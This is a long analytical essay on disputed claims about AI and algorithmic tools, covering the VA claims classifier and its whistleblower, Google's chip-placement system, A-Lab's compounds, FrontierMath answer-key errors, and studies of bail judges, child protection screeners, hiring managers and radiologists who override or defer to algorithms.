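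The result could be due to chance or to differences between the claims, because the VA hadn't assigned them to the two methods at random. Claims that suited the classifier may have been slow for other reasons, although they listed fewer conditions on average. The published analysis also included only claims that arrived and closed within the period, so a claim from November 2020 counted only if staff finished it by the end of January. If the classifier's share of claims was still growing, more of its claims arrived late in the period, and leaving out the slow ones would have made it look faster than it was. The VA could have settled the question by sending alternate claims to the classifier and to staff for a few months.

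If the average delay of five days applied to all 400,000 claims the classifier had processed, veterans waited about two million extra days in total for decisions. The VA would have saved $3.75 per claim.

### The fellow's removal

The VA approved the fellow's blog post about the problems. According to Santiago, it then reissued CAAPI with the same classifier and resumed using it on claims. The 2021 analysis contains a possible defence of this decision. The new version would add special issues and other tags, such as one that gives homeless veterans priority, as soon as a claim arrived. In the fellow's model, late changes to those tags accounted for many more days than the first entry of a claim did. The system could therefore have been faster even with the same classifier, but the VA had reason to test the new version before using it on real claims.

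In May the fellow took his concerns to the chief technology officer. The department withdrew the tool in July, saying its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July 2021 and rated his performance "Fully Successful".

The withdrawal largely settles the technical dispute in the fellow's favour, because the VA accepted that its main claim for the tool was probably false. The VA didn't have to accept that the tool caused a five-day delay, and the tool could still have been worth keeping for the labour it saved, even if it saved no time.

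### What the Federal Circuit decided

The fellow appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about being fired. The board dismissed his whistleblower appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered why the VA had removed him. On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the board's decision in case No. 25-1114 (see also Lyskawa, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Revives VA Fellow's AI Whistleblower Claim*).

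Federal law protects employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement, but an ordinary policy disagreement doesn't qualify. At this stage, the fellow only had to credibly allege that he had reasonably believed he was reporting something serious enough to qualify. The judges called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". Since the VA handles over 1.5 million claims a year, they thought putting an unmodified tool back on live claims could plausibly be an error "not debatable among reasonable people".

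A concurring opinion warned that the ruling shouldn't discourage experiments to reduce the claims backlog. That concern is reasonable, because managers who must defend every failed pilot against a charge of gross mismanagement may stop running them. But the same opinion noted that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. The fellow complained that the VA had continued after a test gave a bad result, which is different from running a pilot that fails.

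More than five years after losing his job, the fellow has won the right to have his case heard, but the ruling doesn't decide whether the VA retaliated. He still has to show that his disclosures contributed to his removal, and the timing supports him. If he does, the VA can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway.

The VA now uses newer tools, including Automated Decision Support, which retrieves information for claims processors. Average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, according to a statement quoted by Government Executive (2026). Staffing, rules and the mix of claims can also change over time, so the fall doesn't show what the tool contributed. The fellow's comparison of claims entered by the two methods in the same period was a better test. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from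 Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the newer systems often produce incorrect information and slow examiners down. A VA official replied that trained employees decide every claim. Employees also decided the claims entered by CAAPI, so human decisions don't rule out this kind of delay.

### Google's chip layouts

A Google employee also disputed one of the company's claims about an AI system. A section of a computer chip contains macros, which are large components such as memory units, and up to millions of tiny standard cells that carry out the logic. Engineers can spend months arranging them. In June 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system took under six hours to produce layouts that equalled or beat those of human experts on power use, speed and area.

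The system is a neural network, a kind of statistical model, that learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It puts one macro at a time on a grid. When all the macros are in place, a simpler program arranges the standard cells in clusters around them, and the software calculates a cost:

*cost* = *wire length* + *λ* × *congestion* + *γ* × *density*

To estimate wire length, the software draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components and adds its width to its height. For three components at grid points (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the result is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how many wires must share the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The engineers choose the weights *λ* and *γ*. A lower cost gives the network a higher reward, so over many attempts it becomes more likely to make choices that lead to low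 costs.

This cost is a quick substitute for the real speed and power use that engineers care about. They learn those only after other programs have completed the design, which takes much longer than calculating the cost. A system can therefore get very good at reducing the cost without producing a better chip.

Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google whose job included evaluating the chip project, according to Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He and several colleagues wrote a paper arguing that an older method, simulated annealing, could do better than the learning system. Google refused to publish the paper, saying it didn't meet the company's standards. The company fired Chatterjee in March 2022 and has said it had cause.

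Simulated annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. In the usual version, it accepts a change that worsens the score by *Δ* with probability *e*^(−*Δ*/*T*), where *T* falls as the search continues. When *Δ* is 2, it accepts the change about 61% of the time with *T* at 4, but only about 2% of the time with *T* at 0.5. A learning system that can't beat simulated annealing is hard to justify, because annealing needs no training.

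### The dispute over pre-training

After Google released code for its system in 2022, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested it and published their results in 2023 as *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They rebuilt parts of the method that Google hadn't released and ran the whole system on publicly available designs. It usually did worse than a leading commercial program, and often worse than simulated annealing or a human expert. They also found that the system's quick score for a layout was a poor guide to the quality of the finished design.

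Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego team hadn't pre-trained the network by letting it practise on other chip sections before it tackled a new one. Learning from earlier designs was the main advantage the *Nature* paper claimed over older methods. They also said the team had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience for the network and half as many graphics processors as Google had, had stopped training too early, and had tested the system on designs that used older chip technology than Google's.

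These objections are serious, because the system learns from experience and the San Diego team tested it without any. But the team had some reason to think the test was fair. Google hadn't released a pre-trained model at the time. Google had also written in the notes to its code that, on one open processor design, training from scratch had matched or beaten the pre-trained result in the *Nature* paper.

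The critics also objected that the Google team had given its software a starting layout from a commercial program without saying so in the paper. If that layout contained useful information about where components should go, the learning system deserved less credit for the result. The Google team answered that it had used the starting layout only to group the standard cells, and that it never gave the network the layout's macro positions.

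Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Google had used the system to design its own AI processors, and Igor Markov, who published another long critique, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software. These interests make an independent test more valuable, though they don't make anyone's measurements wrong.

The San Diego results are strong evidence that the released system, without pre-training, offered no general advantage over existing methods. They don't refute the claim about a pre-trained system working on Google's own chips. Google's continued use of the system is some evidence for that claim, although a company can keep using a method that is merely good enough. A decisive test would give every method the same recent chip designs and a fixed computing budget, let Google pre-train its network first, and compare the finished designs for power and speed. The main obstacle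 is that the most relevant designs are trade secrets.

### The journal and the lawsuit

In September 2023 *Nature*'s editors added a note warning readers that they were investigating concerns about the paper's performance claims. That month Kahng retracted a 2021 commentary in the same journal in which he had praised the work. A year later *Nature* published an addendum in which the Google team described its method in more detail and pointed to a pre-trained model that anyone could download. The journal didn't retract the paper, but its editors hadn't run the two methods against each other.

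Chatterjee sued Google in a California court in May 2022, alleging wrongful termination and a violation of the state's whistleblower law. His lawyers call Google's statements about the system "fraudulent" in the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Ortiz Law Office, 2023). In July 2023 a judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out the claims, Bloomberg News reported. Like the Federal Circuit's ruling in the VA case, this ruling concerned whether the lawsuit could continue. The judge didn't decide whether the *Nature* paper was wrong or why Google had fired Chatterjee.

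### A-Lab: known compounds under new names

In November 2023, *Nature* published a paper on A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Other software then analyzed the measurements to determine what the robots had made, and chemists soon disputed its results.

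X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce strong signals, called peaks, at particular angles. Each crystal structure has its own pattern of peaks. Compounds that nobody had made had no measured patterns, so the researchers calculated the patterns from predicted structures. They trained a neural network to recognise the compounds in a sample. A second program then adjusted a calculated pattern to match the measurement as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A-Lab counted an attempt as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

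Two arrangements of the same atoms can produce almost the same X-ray pattern. Suppose a crystal contains two metals in layers 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For layers at distance *d* and X-rays of wavelength *w*, the detector records the first peak at an angle of 2*θ*, where *w* = 2*d* sin *θ*. With a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, that angle is about 22°. If the metals alternate from layer to layer, the structure repeats only every 8 ångströms, which adds a weaker peak at about 11°. A random mix of the metals lacks this extra peak. Both crystals produce a strong peak at 22°, so a chemist who claims to have made the ordered one needs to show the peak at 11°. That peak may be too faint to see when the two metals scatter X-rays almost equally.

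In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns for 43 products, two more than the A-Lab paper's headline count, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. For other products, the calculated pattern matched the measurement too poorly to support the identification.

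Although the X-ray measurements were real, the software's interpretation of them also partly repeated the assumption it was supposed to test. The calculations that proposed the targets assumed that every element had its own place in the crystal, and the software looked for patterns based on those calculations. If its library didn't include the disordered version of a compound, the software couldn't choose it.

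Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and his team maintained that the lab had made the compounds. This is a fair defence of the robots, which may have mixed and heated the powders as planned, but it doesn't support the claim of 41 new compounds, which depends on the software's identifications.

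The chemists' case is strongest where the published pattern plainly doesn't match or the compound was already known. For the possibly disordered compounds, they showed that evidence for a new material was missing, but they didn't prove that the material was absent. Repeating the synthesis and measuring the product with neutrons could settle many of these cases, because neutrons can often distinguish elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

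### FrontierMath: the AI finds mistakes in the answer key

A re-test can also show that the experts were wrong. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to measure AI systems, with support from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Mathematicians wrote the problems and their answers. A program marks a system's answer wrong if it differs from theirs, so if the answer key has a mistake, the program can mark a correct answer wrong.

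On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before changing any scores. It released a corrected version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) includes the numbers of corrections and removals.

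| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

AI helped expose mistakes by the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark. But Epoch credited an AI-assisted review, which may not be the same as noticing that systems taking the test kept giving a different answer from the benchmark's. It also isn't clear how many of the 147 faulty problems the AI found by itself. The first round flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, which is fewer than the final count, and some of those flags may have been wrong.

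The corrections raised the AI systems' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). This suggests that the old answer key understated what the systems could do. But the key may still be right when several systems give the same conflicting answer, because different models tend to share errors.

The Epoch case shows why an expert's answer can't automatically serve as the standard in disputes like those at the VA and Google. It differs from those disputes because Epoch didn't accept the AI's judgement over the objection of a mathematician who defended a problem. In mathematics, whether an answer is mistaken is unusually easy to settle, since a qualified person can work through the proof without trusting either the author or the AI.

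### Access, measurement and protection

| Dispute | Who re-tested | What they could use | What they could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA claims | A fellow at the department | Internal records of claims | Days until a decision |
| Google chips, inside | Chatterjee and colleagues | Access as Google employees | Quality of the layout |
| Google chips, outside | University researchers | Released code and public designs | Cost, and quality of the finished design |
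| A-Lab | University chemists | Published X-ray patterns | Match between pattern and structure |
| FrontierMath | The benchmark's owner | Every problem and answer | Whether the mathematics is correct |

Employees had the most access to data and took the greatest risk. The VA fellow could examine hundreds of thousands of claims that no outsider could see, but the department he criticised could remove him. The San Diego researchers and the chemists didn't work for the institutions they criticised, so those institutions couldn't fire them, but they could test only what had been released. This limit mattered much less for A-Lab than for Google. The A-Lab paper included the patterns that were the evidence for its claims, while Google could reply that the outsiders had tested a different setup from the one it used.

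A measurable result helps only if the institution agrees beforehand that it is the right measure. The VA had promised shorter waits, so it could hardly dispute a test that counted days. Google could argue about training time, computing power and test designs because it hadn't agreed with its critics on a common test. An agency that buys or builds a tool could avoid many of these disputes by writing down the promised benefit, the comparison that would show it and the result that would lead the agency to stop using the tool.

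Whistleblower laws are poorly suited to people who only think a tool doesn't work. The VA fellow had to allege gross mismanagement, and the California law that Chatterjee relied on protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, while a mistaken benchmark comparison is usually legal. An employee who finds an honest error may have to make a more serious accusation to be protected, which gives the employer more reason to fight. An institution could instead give the data to a reviewer outside the project's chain of command and require a written answer before the tool goes back into use. At the VA, such a reviewer would have had the fellow's first findings in March, four months before the department withdrew the tool.

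## Studies of overrides: bail, child protection and hiring

An institution that always follows its algorithm learns little about whether its experts would have done better. Researchers have therefore studied workplaces where people see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. These studies cover thousands of ordinary decisions, most of which never made the news, so they are a better guide than public disputes to how often experts are right. In one American city, most bail judges made outcomes worse when they overrode the algorithm, but child protection workers in Pennsylvania often declined to follow scores that a computer fault had made wrong.

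### Judging an override when one outcome is missing

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether she was right, which is known as the selective labels problem. Researchers can partly get round this where a court assigns cases almost at random, for example by which judge is on shift, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants.

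Suppose three judges each see 1,250 defendants. For each judge, the algorithm rates 1,000 defendants as low risk and recommends releasing them. The table shows what happened to the low-risk defendants. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.

| | Low-risk defendants released | Misconduct among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 77 | 11% |
| Middle judge | 800 | 96 | 12% |
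| Lenient judge | 900 | 117 | 13% |
| Everyone released (estimate) | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 extra releases, so extending the pattern gives 14% if all 1,000 are released. This is an estimate of the algorithm's rate, because it would have released exactly those people.

The middle judge jailed 200 low-risk defendants and released 200 of the 250 whom the algorithm rated as high risk. She released 1,000 people in total, the same number as the algorithm would have. Of these, 160 committed misconduct (64 high-risk defendants and 96 others), compared with 140 under the algorithm, so her overrides added 20 cases.

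A judge can be right that some defendants are riskier than their scores suggest and still do worse than the algorithm. The 200 low-risk people this judge jailed would have accounted for 44 cases (140 − 96), a rate of 22%, which is higher than the rate for the low-risk group as a whole. But the high-risk people she released instead had a rate of 32%.

The comparison keeps the number of releases the same, because otherwise a judge could look skilled just by jailing more people. It also assumes that the pattern continues up to a release rate of 100%, which is fairly safe if some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, but risky if none do. The method estimates the combined effect of a judge's overrides, so it can't show whether a particular override was right.

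### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm is a statistical model that adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and parole status. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants.

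The judges could depart from the algorithm's recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that for 90% of the judges, the defendants they released had a higher rate of misconduct than those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The standard error is about 6 percentage points for the 90% figure and about 14 for the 69% figure, so the share who did worse than random selection could plausibly be below half. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% finding in the version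 for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

Experienced judges do worse than chance if the defendants they detain are even slightly less likely to commit misconduct than those they release. About 15.9% of the defendants the judges released committed misconduct, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. This number is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points.

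The finding means that 90% of judges lost more from their bad overrides than they gained from their good ones, not that 90% of overrides were wrong.

The figures also give a fairly direct estimate of what a ban on overrides would have done in this city. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released about 84% of defendants, almost the same share as they actually released. An estimated 13.8% of them would have committed misconduct, about two percentage points less than under the judges' own decisions.

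But the bail judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. A doctor who has treated a patient for weeks, or an assessor who has visited someone's home, knows much more about the person. The result is therefore weaker evidence about banning overrides by experts like them.

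### What set the better judges apart

An estimated 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify them, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the rest. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 percentage points among the weaker judges but lowered it by 1.5 among the rest, so a ban on overrides would also have stopped useful ones.

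The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Only a background in law enforcement did, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a model of each group's habits, which used the same facts as the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. The better judges did better than the model of their habits, which suggests that they had noticed something useful in the rest of the report. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so there would have been less misconduct if they had applied their usual habits consistently and ignored everything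 else.

The reports suggest that the weaker judges gave the wrong weight to some facts about defendants. They were less likely than the better judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

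Other people's cases also influenced the weaker judges. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Usually the judge hadn't been the one who released the violent defendant. These results fit Grove and Meehl's suspicion that inconsistency causes many overrides and can outweigh the real "broken leg" cases.

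### Judges who had other aims

The bail findings all count a judge as wrong if the people she releases miss court or get arrested. But she might have had another aim, such as keeping a parent with their children.

The objection is weaker for bail than for most decisions, because the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may have pursued other aims anyway, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. Some judges may care much more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they compared defendants of the same race, age group, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

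A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness among the weaker judges doesn't explain the main result. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have had. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

Sentencing is different because judges may openly weigh blame, punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk. In 2002 Virginia introduced a points-based statistical model for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. The state chose a cut-off meant to identify the 25% least likely to be convicted of another felony. For this group, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail stay.

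Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of that recommendation by comparing people just either side of the cut-off, who had almost the same risk but differed in whether the box was ticked. Those with the ticked box were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Judges could ignore the box and impose the ordinary guideline sentence without giving a written reason.

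The tool didn't reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young people. Being young is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

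Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The table shows how much the tool increased the sentences of defendants under 23 relative to those of older defendants.

| Effect on defendants under 23, relative to older ones | As judges used the tool | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
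| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Data on reoffending can't show whether the judges were right to spare these defendants, because that depends on how much a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk.

Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. A ban on overrides would have ended this leniency as well as that shown to the young. In the 2024 journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that, in the simulation, it would also have slightly increased reoffending.

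Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people, whatever the law says, and that researchers have mistaken some of this leniency for bad prediction. The comparison within age groups is evidence against that explanation for the mid-Atlantic city. It doesn't rule out every unofficial aim, since a judge may sympathise with people for unrecorded reasons.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

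In 2023, Imai and colleagues reported a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based risk score that uses nine factors. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial, judges received the score in some bail cases and not in others. When they had the score, judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those in the cases without it.

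The trial included 1,891 cases, which is large for a court experiment but small for detecting modest effects. If half the cases were in each group and about 30% of defendants had a given outcome, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 points in the mid-Atlantic study. It also tested whether seeing a score improves a judge's decisions, not whether decisions based on the score alone would be better.

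In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the Public Safety Assessment alone would have led to more errors than the judges made without it. In particular, it would have meant cash bail more often for people who would not have reoffended. So a rule forbidding overrides would probably have made that court's decisions worse.

This is nearly the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result, although both tools are simple points systems. One possible reason is that the mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times. The judges may also have differed in skill, and those in the trial chose between requiring a signature and a small or large cash payment, not simply between release and detention. An agency therefore can't assume that its algorithm will outperform its staff because a different algorithm did so elsewhere.

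### Hiring managers who made exceptions

A manager who rejects an applicant never sees how that person would have done the job, so hiring raises the same problem as bail. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies introduced an online test of personality, thinking skills and responses to work situations. A statistical model used the answers to rate each applicant green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

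The companies cared most about how long people stayed, because half of new workers left within about 99 days and several weeks of that time were paid training. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. These gaps probably understate how well the test worked. If managers hired yellow applicants only when something else impressed them, the yellows they hired were better than those they rejected.

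Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went without a job. They couldn't see how the rejected applicants would have done, so they compared managers with similar groups of applicants. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, the hires of those who made more exceptions should have stayed longer.

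The researchers found no evidence that exceptions led to higher output among the roughly one quarter of hires whose tasks per hour the companies counted. This is some evidence against the possibility that managers were choosing people who worked well, even if they didn't stay long. Managers might still have valued qualities that tasks per hour don't measure, such as honesty or kindness to customers.

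A larger weakness is that the data didn't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the study recorded an exception even though the manager had followed the test. Jobs that good applicants refuse may be jobs that people soon leave, which would make exceptions look harmful even if managers chose well. The researchers tried to limit this problem but couldn't eliminate it.

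The study supports making exceptions harder for managers who make many of them, but it doesn't show that companies should forbid them, because managers who made few may have used them well. A company could test this by asking managers to give a reason for each exception in advance, then checking which reasons predicted that the worker would stay.

### A computer fault in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool based on two statistical models. One predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home and the other whether someone will report the child again. Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest for any child in the family. If the removal score is at least 18, the tool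 marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that a fault had given the models wrong information. Database searches had returned zeros where a family did have a record, such as earlier contact with child welfare services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for cases up to December 2017 and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

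This kind of fault is informative because it changed the displayed score while the family's circumstances stayed the same. Deliberately giving child protection workers false scores would be unethical, and people may behave differently in a laboratory exercise where no child is at risk. If the screeners had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was right.

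Child protection screeners did not simply follow the scores on their screens when those scores were wrong. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all families marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed.

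The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Those services are an indirect measure because a social worker decided to offer them, and nobody knows what happened to the children whose cases the screeners closed. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the corrected calculation, whether or not it predicted harm. Some corrected scores may include facts that emerged after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was, though De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this mattered less than the false zeros.

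The screeners could still open the county's records and see the information that the fault had hidden from the models. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Newer screeners who have always had a score might check the records less carefully.

If the county had required every decision to follow the displayed score, it would have had to investigate all the families flagged by mistake. With their supervisors' approval, screeners declined to investigate 43% of them. But the study didn't test whether screeners do better than the tool when its information is correct. Screeners also declined to investigate many correctly flagged families, perhaps because of what the caller had said or because an investigation had recently ended, and it's impossible to tell from the data whether those decisions were wise.

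### Limits short of a ban

The bail and Allegheny results are compatible, because the same people can be good at noticing faulty data and bad at improving on a correctly calculated score. Suppose that overrides add 2 mistakes per 100 cases when the algorithm's data are right and prevent 10 per 100 when the data are wrong. Banning overrides would then reduce mistakes overall only if fewer than one case in six had faulty data. An agency therefore needs to know how often its data are wrong to work out whether a ban would help.

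An institution could also let staff correct the information an algorithm uses but not its result. In Allegheny, a screener who noticed a missing record could have entered it and had the software recalculate the score. This would preserve the consistency that supporters of fixed rules want, but it wouldn't help an Australian aged care assessor who knows something important that the questionnaire has no place for.

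A court could instead restrict overrides to the judges who use them well. Judges' skill in the mid-Atlantic city was fairly stable. If a judge's early cases suggested that she would do one point worse than the algorithm, she did about 0.7 points worse on average in her later cases. But each judge has only a few hundred cases, so many judges' results are too uncertain to justify taking away their discretion. The public also might not accept judges with unequal powers.

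Restricting overrides by type of case may be more practical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor. Rambachan later used the same data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case was better or worse depending on the weight given to avoiding misconduct relative to avoiding detention.

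Another option is to pressure experts to comply, but this may affect only one kind of recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

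Judges may worry more about releasing someone who commits a crime than about jailing someone who wouldn't have, since voters and reporters see only the first mistake. A recommendation of release can reduce that worry because the judge can cite it if the decision is criticized. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A court could therefore prevent some needless detentions by changing what the algorithm recommends, while leaving judges free to disagree.

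## Experiments: why people and organisations side with the machine

Professionals may follow an algorithm because they believe it or, as some bail judges may do, to protect themselves from blame. Court records can't show how often each happens. Experiments come closer, because researchers can give people wrong advice on purpose and measure how they respond. Most of these experiments test one person at a time, so they explain much better why experts defer to an algorithm than why a department or an insurer prefers one.

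### Wrong advice for radiologists

Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories, known as BI-RADS, which help determine a woman's next step in care. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

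| Radiologists | Number | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, with *r* between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

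The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Accepting all 40 suggestions in the second set would have produced 28 correct ratings. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 25 correct ratings and the very experienced between 28 and 29. A hospital comparing these totals might conclude that its junior staff only made the system's answers worse, even though the system was wrong 30% of the time.

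That conclusion would be premature because, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, the experiment didn't measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. They might have done better alone, or the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate anyway.

A 2026 study led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham did include readings without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study used 60 mammograms, and that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers looking at these scans less often and for less time. Some readers may therefore never have seen a cancer they would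 have found alone. An expert influenced in this way has no objection to record, so the file shows only that the expert and the machine agreed.

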